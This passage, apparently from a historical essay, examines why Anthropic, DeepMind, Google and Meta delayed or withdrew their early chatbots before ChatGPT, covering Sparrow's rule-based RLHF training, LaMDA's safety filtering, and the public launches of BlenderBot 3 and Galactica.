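A lack of staff is a good explanation for why Anthropic did not open a free public website in mid-2022, but a weaker one for why it did not sell access to a few dozen businesses, which would have taken far fewer people and far less computing power. Anthropic could probably have run a small customer trial, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so its size is unlikely to be the whole reason.

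### The dispute over a promise to stay behind the frontier

Some people saw the decision to keep Claude internal as part of a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, understood that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern got the same impression from talking with Amodei. Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, reportedly had that impression too.

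Anthropic's releases were consistent with such a policy for a year. The Claude released in March 2023 was weaker than GPT-4. Claude 2 was also weaker overall, though it could handle longer texts than other widely available models.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3. Perrigo reported that it was, by some measures, the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. People then argued publicly about Moskovitz's understanding of the policy, and Gwern described his own conversation with Amodei.

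Several Anthropic employees replied that the company had never made an explicit commitment. They suggested that holding back might have been a general priority in its first years, but only for that period. One employee who joined in 2023 had been involved in AI safety circles since before Anthropic existed, and had barely heard of the supposed promise until Claude 3 came out. This employee agreed that Anthropic staff used to talk about thinking carefully before releasing models, but had always understood them to be discussing strategy rather than making a binding commitment.

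A critic replied that another employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022. The first employee had seen the second employee's message and thought it referred to the same general talk about strategy.

The case that Anthropic made a promise therefore rests on people's memories of private conversations. Both sides can cite Anthropic's March 2023 essay. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it released Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic would follow the same rule for its next release.

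But Anthropic described these as aims, and used the word "commitments" for a plan to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. It also warned in the same essay against falling far behind the frontier.

Critics do not think the lack of a written promise settles the matter. Investors and prospective employees had to decide whether to help a company that was building technology it considered dangerous. If several attentive people left conversations with Amodei believing the same false thing, he had at least been unclear about something important to them. Critics also object that Anthropic never announced a change of policy, so people found out from the release. Their explanations range from honest misunderstanding to deliberate deception, and there is too little public evidence to decide between them.

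Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company has to be able to change its strategy when circumstances change. Anthropic held back in 2022 to avoid starting a race, and by 2024 the race was well under way. In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, Mann recalls that the founders first expected to have to choose between safety and keeping up with competitors, but came to believe that each helped the other. His example is Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model. Users liked its character, which he credits to alignment research.

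Defenders can also point to a commitment that Anthropic did make. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. This rule applies regardless of how a model compares with its rivals. The policy that Moskovitz and Gwern believed in would instead depend on whether a rival had already released something as good. Claude 3's lead over GPT-4 would have broken that policy, but did not by itself break the published one.

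Amodei's phrase "one-time overhang" supports the defenders, because it implies that the reason for waiting permanently disappeared once another company released a chatbot. But he used it in 2026, two years after the argument over Claude 3, so it cannot show what he told investors in 2022.

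## DeepMind's Sparrow: published in September 2022 and never released

DeepMind gave its reasons for not deploying Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out, so hindsight cannot have shaped them, whereas Anthropic did not explain why it had kept Claude internal until three months after ChatGPT's release. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (22 September 2022) described Sparrow as "a research model and proof of concept" and gave no release date. Four months later Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, spoke of letting selected outsiders try it, but there is no public sign that this happened.

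### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, somewhat more than Anthropic's assistant had. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) first prompted Chinchilla to respond like a helpful assistant. They later used this version as a baseline to see how much their training had added.

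DeepMind's researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, drawing on earlier research into harmful language and on advice from experts. Some prohibited abuse, such as threats and hateful or insulting comments. Others barred it from giving financial advice or pretending to be human.

In ordinary conversations, paid participants saw several possible replies to the same message and chose the one they liked best. In adversarial conversations, they tried to trick the model into breaking a particular rule, then judged whether it had. Anthropic had mostly let its crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, but DeepMind asked its participants this narrower question so the researchers could see which rule the model had broken.

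The researchers used these judgements to train two kinds of reward model. A preference model scored each reply by how likely people were to choose it, much as InstructGPT's reward model did. A rule model took a conversation and the text of one rule as input, and estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken that rule. Because the rule was part of the input, a single model could check all 23 rules, and Glaese and colleagues found that this used the participants' judgements efficiently.

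During reinforcement learning, the training program added the two kinds of score together and adjusted Sparrow towards replies with a higher total, so a reply that people would like could still get a low total if it probably broke a rule. The practice conversations started from a collection of questions, earlier conversations with participants, Sparrow's conversations with itself, and questions that another language model had written to provoke Sparrow. When Sparrow answered a user, it drafted eight replies and sent the one with the best combined score.

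Sparrow could also search the web with Google and show the passage that supported its answer. Participants compared replies with and without this evidence, so the preference model learned when evidence was useful.

### How well Sparrow followed its rules

When participants asked factual questions, they judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. DeepMind asked them to judge only plausibility and evidence because it considered the answers difficult even for experts to verify. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Sparrow was right. An answer could meet both criteria while repeating a mistake from a web page, and some of the remaining 22% may have been correct answers with poor evidence.

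Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The prompted baseline broke rules roughly three times as often. Participants also preferred Sparrow's replies to those of the baselines, so DeepMind had made the chatbot safer without making it less useful. Anthropic's researchers had struggled with this when their assistant became evasive.

An 8% failure rate is good for a research project, but less comfortable for a public website. Someone who wants a chatbot to misbehave can simply try again. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

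$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{10} \approx 0.57$$

People who try to make a chatbot break its rules learn from failure and share the tricks that work, so real attempts are not independent. But most users never try, so the rate of rule-breaking in ordinary use should be much lower than 8%.

The training did not reduce bias. Glaese and colleagues distinguished between harm visible in a single reply, such as an insult, and harm that appears only across many replies. If a chatbot assumes that a nurse is a woman or a surgeon is a man, the guess may look harmless, but thousands of such guesses add up to a stereotype. The participants judged one conversation at a time, so their feedback did little to discourage such patterns.

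Glaese and colleagues measured bias with three standard tests, two of which examine how a model connects pronouns with occupations. The third includes questions that the text does not give enough information to answer, to see whether the model relies on a stereotype. Training with human feedback did not generally reduce bias compared with the prompted baseline, and the researchers reported that it could make bias worse. Ouyang and colleagues had found similar results with InstructGPT.

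### DeepMind's reasons in September 2022

DeepMind's clearest explanation came from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher and one of the paper's senior authors. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, he said DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He would not predict whether Sparrow would lead to a general assistant or to specialised business software, and said of such applications, "We're not close to there."

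In its announcement, DeepMind had acknowledged that Sparrow sometimes invented facts or went off topic, and that people could still trick it into breaking its rules. DeepMind had also tested it only in English. The Express Tribune's *DeepMind's new chatbot uses Google Search, humans to give better answers*, which relayed *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, also described Sparrow as needing more development before anyone could use it.

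Glaese and colleagues also wrote that Sparrow's rules would "require substantial expansion" before real-world use. DeepMind wanted policymakers, social scientists, ethicists and the people affected to help write a better set, and Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind's researchers obviously couldn't decide the rules alone. He imagined a hierarchy, with a few general rules at the top and many detailed ones for particular cases. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist outside DeepMind, doubted that fixed rules could cover rare cases or keep up as norms changed. He would have preferred a system that learned its rules and adjusted them over time.

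The choice of rules mattered to DeepMind because the method works with any rules. Glaese and colleagues warned that a developer could use it to enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. They thought it was important to settle who controls the rules and whether the people affected can see them.

These reasons set a high but vague standard for release. Irving compared Sparrow with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists can measure a protein's shape, so DeepMind could tell when AlphaFold was right. Irving said that conversation involves "mushy questions and humans", and that nobody will ever fully define success. DeepMind never stated how accurate Sparrow would have to be before the public could use it, or how often it could break its rules.

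DeepMind's stated concerns were about Sparrow itself, and would have applied even if no other company had been building a chatbot. Neither Irving nor the announcement mentioned a fear of starting a race, whereas Anthropic has mentioned its wish not to speed others up in every account it has given.

OpenAI had sold access to InstructGPT since January 2022 despite knowing it had similar flaws, so flaws alone don't explain why DeepMind didn't release Sparrow. The two companies also differed in how many flaws they would accept in a system that outsiders could use, and in whether they were trying to sell one.

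### The claim that DeepMind postponed Sparrow

Some later accounts imply that DeepMind planned to release Sparrow in September 2022 and then changed its mind. Bourne (2023), in *Google's DeepMind might release ChatGPT competitor Sparrow this year*, wrote on 17 January that DeepMind had "postponed Sparrow's release over public safety concerns" the previous September. Bourne works for EMARKETER, a market research company, and his article links to a British newspaper report for its news about Sparrow.

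That report, The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* (2023), does not mention a postponement. It opens with Hassabis's remarks about a possible release in 2023 and only later describes the September paper.

From the public evidence, DeepMind appears to have built Sparrow as research, considered it unfit for the public and not yet decided whether to release it. Neither DeepMind's announcement nor Irving's interview mentions a planned release date or a cancelled launch, so they don't show that DeepMind postponed a release. Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind had "not deployed" the system, which could easily become "postponed" in a summary written four months later, when chatbots were widely seen as future products. DeepMind may have had private release plans that it abandoned.

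ChatGPT's success also changed how people read the September paper, which DeepMind had published before ChatGPT came out. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, in the newsletter of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, introduced the paper by mentioning speculation that ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, and presented it as showing how Google might deal with offensive or untruthful replies.

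### Hassabis's remarks about a private beta

In a TIME profile published in January 2023, Hassabis said DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow some time that year. He also advised other developers against moving fast and breaking things, a reference to an old Facebook motto. He compared some of them to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, and said AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation.

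Hassabis gave this warning before ChatGPT came out, although readers took it as criticism of OpenAI's launch. When TIME interviewed him again later in 2023, the interviewer recalled that he had already given the warning when they last spoke, in November 2022, and Hassabis agreed. He may well have had OpenAI in mind, since it had released other products by then.

The remark about a private beta could date from the same conversation. If so, DeepMind was considering letting outsiders try Sparrow before ChatGPT put any pressure on the company. But the profile compares Sparrow's features with ChatGPT's, so TIME must have written at least some of this passage after 30 November, and DeepMind may have supplied new information then.

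According to the profile, DeepMind was taking its time so that it could work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said. This reason is much narrower than the ones Irving had given, and slightly odd, because the Sparrow of September 2022 could already show the evidence for its answers. Perhaps DeepMind wanted to make the citations more reliable, since 22% of Sparrow's answers had not been both plausible and supported by evidence.

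Other publications soon made the plan sound firmer than it was, so someone who read only their articles would think that DeepMind later broke a promise. TechRadar's *Google's DeepMind says it'll launch a more grown-up ChatGPT rival soon* anticipated a "public beta" later that year, although Hassabis had said only that DeepMind was considering a private one. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that Hassabis had told TIME that DeepMind would release Sparrow more widely in 2023.

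Hassabis defended the general idea of waiting. He told Axios that developers could put protections in place "beforehand rather than just fixing them after the fact". When Axios asked about the suspicion that Google had held back its chatbots to protect its search engine, he said the issue was responsibility, not fear, but admitted that a company has to respond to "the current dynamics".

By the time of the 2023 World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis was under pressure to help Google compete. Fulterer (2023), who interviewed him there for the Swiss newspaper NZZ, wrote in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* that it was now up to him and his staff to release Google's rival to ChatGPT. Hassabis said he had not expected ChatGPT to spread so quickly. He said he knew such systems well, but Google and DeepMind had not released theirs for testing.

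He also said errors worried him because a mistake does little harm in a chatbot meant for entertainment but can do more in one that gives medical advice, and developers cannot test a learning system completely. When Fulterer asked when people could try Google's product, he gave no date. He said DeepMind was still working out what the product had to be able to do and might begin with a beta version. By then he seemed to be talking about whatever chatbot Google and DeepMind would offer together, rather than Sparrow in particular.

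### The merger and the end of Sparrow

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Two months later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. TIME described the merger as a reaction to ChatGPT, which had caught Google "flat-footed". Hassabis said the new organisation could move faster and coordinate the large engineering projects that big models required. Its main project was Gemini, a family of models that would handle text, images and other media.

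After the merger, Hassabis confirmed to TIME that "we didn't release Sparrow in the end as a stand-alone model." He said DeepMind had still used what it learned about making a model follow rules, and that the error rate had fallen from 10% to 1%. He did not define the error or say which model had reached 1%. The 10% is close to the 8% of attacks on Sparrow that succeeded, so he may have been describing a similar test, but only Glaese and colleagues' result has a published method.

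He also said it was easy to make a model either accurate or creative, but much harder to make it both. DeepMind had to improve the model's behaviour without making it duller or less willing to answer.

Hassabis's phrase "in the end" suggests that DeepMind had seriously considered releasing Sparrow. Nobody has said exactly when it dropped the idea. The most likely reason is the merger, since Google already had Bard and was building Gemini, so it had little use for a separate chatbot based on a model from early 2022. But DeepMind could have abandoned the private beta earlier, when Google chose to launch Bard.

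Hassabis seems to have kept his preference for staged releases. According to notes on a later podcast, *Demis Hassabis*, that a listener posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he favours red-teaming, then a closed beta, then a public release. A private beta of Sparrow would have been the second step.

Sparrow's other authors have said little in public about why DeepMind didn't release it. Rory Greig gave a talk about the project in Edinburgh on 17 February, probably in 2023, because his employer was still called DeepMind. According to the abstract (Bayes Centre, *Talk*), chatbots still have "serious challenges" with reliability, bias, toxic replies and people who exploit their weaknesses. This fits Irving's explanation, but Greig was describing the whole field.

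Irving later left for the UK government's AI Safety Institute, where he became chief scientist. He gave his reasons in *Why I joined AISI*, under the heading that coordination is "important and under-resourced". Seeing one laboratory hold back a chatbot and another release one may have contributed to this concern, although Irving had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI and could have reached the same view in many other ways.

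Two of the paper's authors went on to run Google DeepMind. Hassabis led it until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as TBPN's *What Just Happened at Google DeepMind?* reported. Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him, according to Latent Space.

### What else may have influenced DeepMind

Irving's explanation is well documented but may be incomplete, because DeepMind was not a normal software company. When Google bought it in 2014, the two agreed that DeepMind would pursue general AI, meaning systems with the full range of human mental abilities, and use AI to speed up science. Hassabis described this arrangement after DeepMind merged with Google Brain, when Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, asked him why DeepMind had worked on games and proteins while Google Brain worked on language models.

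DeepMind therefore had no obvious reason to run a public chatbot in 2022. Google, which already had billions of users, was the natural part of Alphabet to offer one. Irving was interested in Sparrow mainly as a step towards safer AI. He hoped that people would one day use conversation to supervise systems too complex for them to understand unaided, and DeepMind ended its announcement by inviting people to apply for jobs on his team. On this reading, Sparrow was an experiment that DeepMind completed and published, rather than a product it withheld.

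This is an inference, but good evidence supports it. It also explains why DeepMind never set a standard that Sparrow had to meet, since researchers who don't plan to launch something don't need to decide when it is ready.

Hassabis's scientific interests would probably also have led him to give AlphaFold more attention than Sparrow, even if Sparrow had been faultless. He told Fulterer that his "research soul" was disappointed by how well language models worked with little more than additional data and computing power. He described chatbots to Axios as "somewhat toy demonstrations" that lacked planning, reasoning and memory. However, he made both remarks in early 2023, when he also had reason to play down a rival's success.

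It is harder to say whether concern for Google's reputation held Sparrow back. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who published a book about Hassabis in 2026, has argued that belonging to Google slowed DeepMind down. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) summarises his view as "reputational drag". A large company has more to lose from an offensive or false reply than a start-up does, and Google was cautious with its own chatbot, LaMDA. But no public evidence shows that anyone at Google or Alphabet stopped DeepMind from releasing Sparrow.

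Alphabet kept control of DeepMind after talks about giving it a separate legal structure failed in 2021. DeepMind also had its own ethics committee, chaired by Lila Ibrahim, who told TIME that the laboratory operated "with a lot of freedom". Asked what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, she said only that the issue had not come up. In its profile, TIME did not report whether the committee ever discussed Sparrow.

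It does report a discussion about Chinchilla, the model on which Sparrow was based. DeepMind had discovered how to get more capability out of the same computing power, and its ethics committee considered whether publishing this would help less scrupulous companies build powerful models without adequate safeguards. DeepMind published anyway, partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know". So in 2022 DeepMind did worry about helping competitors through a paper that made models cheaper to build, while Anthropic also worried about demonstrations of a finished chatbot.

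Mallaby's account makes the two companies' motives sound more alike. Rosa Del Mar's *Competition Overrides Safety And Undermines Single Actor Governance* (2026) summarises it as saying that both DeepMind and Anthropic hesitated because chatbots produced toxic replies and invented facts, and that both saw OpenAI's launch as opportunistic and unfair. The reason given for DeepMind's hesitation matches what Irving said at the time. DeepMind could only have resented the launch after it happened, and the resentment is evidence that it had expected other laboratories to wait too.

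Hassabis similarly admitted at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that Google had not expected OpenAI to release ChatGPT before fixing its defects, or the public to embrace it in spite of them, according to ChannelNews' *MWC*. If DeepMind made the same assumption in September 2022, it would have seen little risk in spending another year improving Sparrow, because it would not have expected a rival to release a chatbot first.

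Hassabis told Abram in a much later interview, *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, that if he had had his way, the technology would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold. That was his view after years of competition. He was more flexible in the autumn of 2022, if his remark about a private beta does date from that November.

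## Google's unreleased LaMDA and Meta's public chatbots

Google described a chatbot called Meena in a research paper in January 2020, more than two years before DeepMind described Sparrow. It showed Meena's much larger successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Google's executives repeatedly turned down requests from the company's researchers to let outsiders use the chatbot. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put two language models on public websites in 2022 and took one of them down within three days.

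### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. Noam Shazeer later joined him. Shazeer had co-invented the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. In an interview covered by Business Insider (2023), he recalled that De Freitas recruited "an army" of colleagues who neglected their day jobs to help.

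Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, gave Meena 2.6 billion parameters and trained it on 40 billion words of public conversations from social media. They tracked how well it predicted the next piece of text with a standard measure called perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or part of a word that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of predictions. A perfect model would score 1. Meena scored 10.2, which means its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

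Crowdworkers then judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. A program that said only "I don't know" and "ok" made sense 70% of the time and was never specific, so its two scores averaged 35%. Meena averaged 79%, people 86%, and the best of the older chatbots 56%.

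Versions of Meena with lower perplexity got higher scores from the crowdworkers, and the correlation was very strong. This suggested that Google could make a chatbot talk almost like a person by training a bigger or better model.

The test did not measure how Meena responded when people provoked it, because the researchers never encouraged anyone to do so. When MIT Technology Review covered the announcement, Google said it would not release a public demo until it had vetted the model.

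### How Google trained LaMDA to be safer

LaMDA stands for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The largest version described in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena and nearly twice as many as Sparrow. Google trained this version on 1.56 trillion words, using 1,024 of its own chips for about 58 days.

Making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but did little for safety. The researchers therefore wrote safety objectives based on Google's AI Principles, which the company had adopted in 2018, around the time employees protested against its work for the US military. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, chatting normally, raising sensitive topics or trying to make it break the objectives. Other crowdworkers marked the replies that broke an objective.

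The researchers used these labels to train LaMDA to rate its own drafts. For each message it wrote several possible replies and discarded those that it rated as too likely to be unsafe. It then sent the remaining reply with the highest score on this formula:

$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The researchers then had LaMDA rate 2.5 million conversation turns from its original training data and trained it further on the 800,000 that scored well enough.

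LaMDA also learned to check facts with a search system, a calculator and a translator before it answered. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was famous decades before her first solo exhibition. After two searches, it dropped the claim and mentioned her training in Japanese flower arrangement instead. When LaMDA used these tools, known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that it was still far behind the crowdworkers on safety and factual support.

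Google used human ratings to filter LaMDA's replies and choose examples for it to imitate. It did not use RLHF, which adjusts a model towards higher ratings through reinforcement learning. Filtering can work well against attacks, as it did in Anthropic's red-teaming study.

### Requests to release the chatbot

The fullest account of the arguments inside Google is a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Much of it comes from unnamed current and former employees.

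Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer also asked Google to offer a public demo, give outside researchers access to the chatbot and build it into Google Assistant, a voice-controlled helper with more than 500 million monthly users. Assistant's developers experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demo.

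Some employees worried about a repeat of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and users soon got it to express support for Adolf Hitler. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced LaMDA at the company's annual conference with two recorded conversations, in which it spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

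By then De Freitas and Shazeer were losing patience. Pichai personally asked them to stay, but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies. The next year, the company released chatbots that play well-known figures such as Socrates. Shazeer said they had decided they would have "more luck launching stuff as a startup". They were thus willing to release similar technology once it no longer carried Google's name, although a false statement matters less from a chatbot imitating Socrates than from a search company.

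Google engineer Blake Lemoine said the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it after his claim that the chatbot was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google fired him that year after he published his conversations with LaMDA. In his account, Lemoine himself played a large part in the decision.

At that conference Google instead announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that let people try LaMDA in three narrow exercises. They could explore an imaginary place, break a goal into steps or talk about dogs. In August, Google began admitting small groups of registered users in the United States. Users in this staged release could not bring their own questions about work, school or health, so Google could learn little from it about how people would use an open-ended chatbot.

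### What Google's leaders told staff in December 2022

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had "had Lamda for a while". Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt Google more, because people have to trust the answers they get from it (CNBC, reposted by Newsio, 2022).

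Dean told staff that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving "more conservatively" for that reason. He said Google wanted to put its language models into prominent products but had so far used them mostly behind the scenes. He said publicly available models generated false statements and might output, for example, that elephants lay the largest eggs. He thought accuracy was especially important for anything like search, and that bias, toxicity and safety were just as important in other uses.

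CNBC pointed out that billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed one million users. At the same error rate, more users mean more harm. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and everyone asks one question, a million users receive 100 harmful answers and a billion receive 100,000. A company can limit this harm by admitting fewer people, as Google had done with AI Test Kitchen. Doing so protects its reputation less, because a single tester can post a bad answer online and newspapers will report it as the company's.

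Dean and Pichai's explanation fits Google's behaviour since 2020, although they had reason to make the wait sound deliberate because their staff had just questioned it. The explanation is also more believable because it cites the risk to Google's reputation. An executive who only wanted to make Google look good would have talked about protecting users instead.

Google may also have been protecting its income. The *Journal* reported that executives worried about how public AI demos would affect search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on links, including paid ones. The evidence for this motive is weaker because it comes mainly from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and neither Dean nor Pichai mentioned it in the remarks CNBC quoted.

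### What Pichai and Brin have said since

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has been the more critical of the two. In September 2024 he said that Google had been "too timid to deploy" language models because it feared mistakes and embarrassment, according to Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford University in December 2025, Brin (2025) said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He added that Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough after publishing it and had invested too little in computing power for it. He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead "a super smart insight".

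Pichai has put more emphasis on quality. At a Salesforce conference in October 2025, he gave OpenAI credit for releasing first and said Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him as saying the chatbot still had many problems and had not reached a level people would have accepted from Google. Like Dean in 2022, he spoke of "reputational risk", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

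He was more specific in April 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said Google did not have a version of LaMDA fully trained with RLHF, and the one he had seen was "a lot more toxic". He also suggested that OpenAI's work with GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for programmers, had helped it notice something Google missed, because each new model's improvement was more obvious in programming than in ordinary language.

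Pichai's technical explanation is consistent with the LaMDA paper, which describes no reinforcement learning. But Google had the people and chips to train a version of LaMDA with RLHF. OpenAI had published its inexpensive method in early 2022, and DeepMind had used RLHF on Sparrow by September. The lack of an RLHF version therefore looks more like a result of Google's priorities than an obstacle, which supports Brin's complaint that the company didn't take the technology seriously enough.

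### Fear for a reputation and fear of a race

Google waited because it feared that a bad chatbot would damage the company. Anthropic said it feared that a good one would push other companies to build more powerful systems too quickly, so a better chatbot would have eased Google's worry but increased Anthropic's.

Shazeer described Google's choice as a comparison of risk and reward. In simplified form, a company that reasons this way releases a chatbot when

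$$G > pL$$

where $G$ is what it expects to gain, $p$ is the probability of an embarrassing failure and $L$ is the damage that failure would do. Shazeer said Google did not believe a chatbot would become popular enough to justify the risk, so in its view $G$ was small. For a start-up with no reputation to lose, $L$ is small as well, and the same chatbot may be worth releasing.

ChatGPT changed Google's calculation about releasing a chatbot, though it didn't make LaMDA any safer. It showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and got them used to one that made mistakes. Pichai said in 2025 that he had been excited by ChatGPT because he "knew the window had shifted". In February 2023, Google explained the limited release of its chatbot Bard by saying that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, given the excitement about the technology, it wanted testers to have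 Bard even if it was imperfect.

Anthropic also became willing to release its chatbot after ChatGPT came out. It said that the race it had wanted to avoid starting had already begun. In their explanations of Google's delay, Dean, Pichai and Brin have not mentioned a wish to avoid speeding up competitors, so the two companies could have had different reasons for waiting and for changing course after ChatGPT.

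Concern for reputation can protect the public because it gives a company a reason to stop its chatbot from insulting people or giving dangerous advice. It works less well against harm that nobody can trace to one reply, such as the small biases that Sparrow's training failed to remove. It can also lead a company to withhold a useful product only because the product's mistakes would be embarrassing.

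### BlenderBot 3

Like Google, Meta had more to lose than a start-up, but it released its chatbots anyway. In August 2022 it opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described a model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. The researchers published the model's code and weights, and planned to improve it with data from people who used the website. The public launch was part of their research into how a chatbot could learn from ordinary users and become safer.

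Before people could use the chatbot, Meta made them acknowledge that it might say false or offensive things. Within days, users and journalists had published conversations in which it repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and said that Donald Trump was still president. It also criticised Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in some conversations and praised him in others.

Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the offensive answers were painful to see but that developers needed public demonstrations to improve such systems. Meta kept the website open. Pineau's argument resembled OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, and Meta made it about a free public chatbot almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

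### Galactica

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists. *Galactica* (2022) presents it as a way to organise scientific knowledge, trained on a carefully selected collection of research instead of ordinary web pages. Its largest version, with 120 billion parameters, solved 20.4% of the problems on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 8.8% for a much larger Google model. It scored 68.2% on a test of its knowledge of equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3.

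Those results were impressive for 2022, but Galactica still got about four in five of the mathematics problems and almost a third of the equations wrong. On the public website, people could ask it for encyclopedia articles, literature reviews and lecture notes, and it wrote them in the confident style of its sources whether or not the content was true.

Users soon got Galactica to write about the history of bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass. Scientists found that it invented papers and attributed them to real researchers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked it about subjects he knew and found that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative, which he considered dangerous. Other critics objected that Meta had presented a text-prediction program as a source of knowledge.

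Meta took the website down after about three days but left the model available to researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing the site, and asked sarcastically whether the critics were happy.

LeCun had a point about the bears, since anyone who asks for a ridiculous article should expect to get one. The critics also did not show that anyone had been harmed in those three days. But LeCun's reply did not address Black's complaint. Black had asked about his own field, as Meta hoped scientists would, and an invented reference is most likely to mislead someone who asks a sincere question and does not already know the answer.

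### What other laboratories could learn from these launches

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica, when many AI researchers still clearly remembered the criticism. A laboratory deciding whether to release a chatbot could learn from Meta's experience, and from Microsoft's with Tay, that strangers would attack the chatbot within hours, publish its worst answers, and blame the company even if the website carried a warning.

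A developer could learn little from Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica about how often a chatbot trained with RLHF would fail. Tay's behaviour changed in response to users while it was online, which a developer can prevent by leaving the model unchanged between updates. BlenderBot 3 had safety filters, but neither it nor Galactica was trained with RLHF. A screenshot of an offensive answer also shows only that such a failure is possible, not how many conversations went without one. InstructGPT and the assistants at Anthropic and DeepMind were better evidence, because their developers had measured how much RLHF reduced harmful or unhelpful replies.

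Galactica's fabrications were more relevant because RLHF does not reliably stop a model from making things up, as OpenAI had found with InstructGPT. Galactica therefore gave other laboratories good reason to expect that a public chatbot would produce false but convincing answers, even if training had made it polite.

BlenderBot 3 was made for open-ended conversation and Galactica for science, so their reception was little evidence of how many people would want a more helpful general assistant that could draft a letter or explain a piece of code. Both launches embarrassed Meta without doing it any obvious lasting damage, but Google may still have been right to fear for its reputation, because people depended on it for correct answers in a way they did not depend on Meta.

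## Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022

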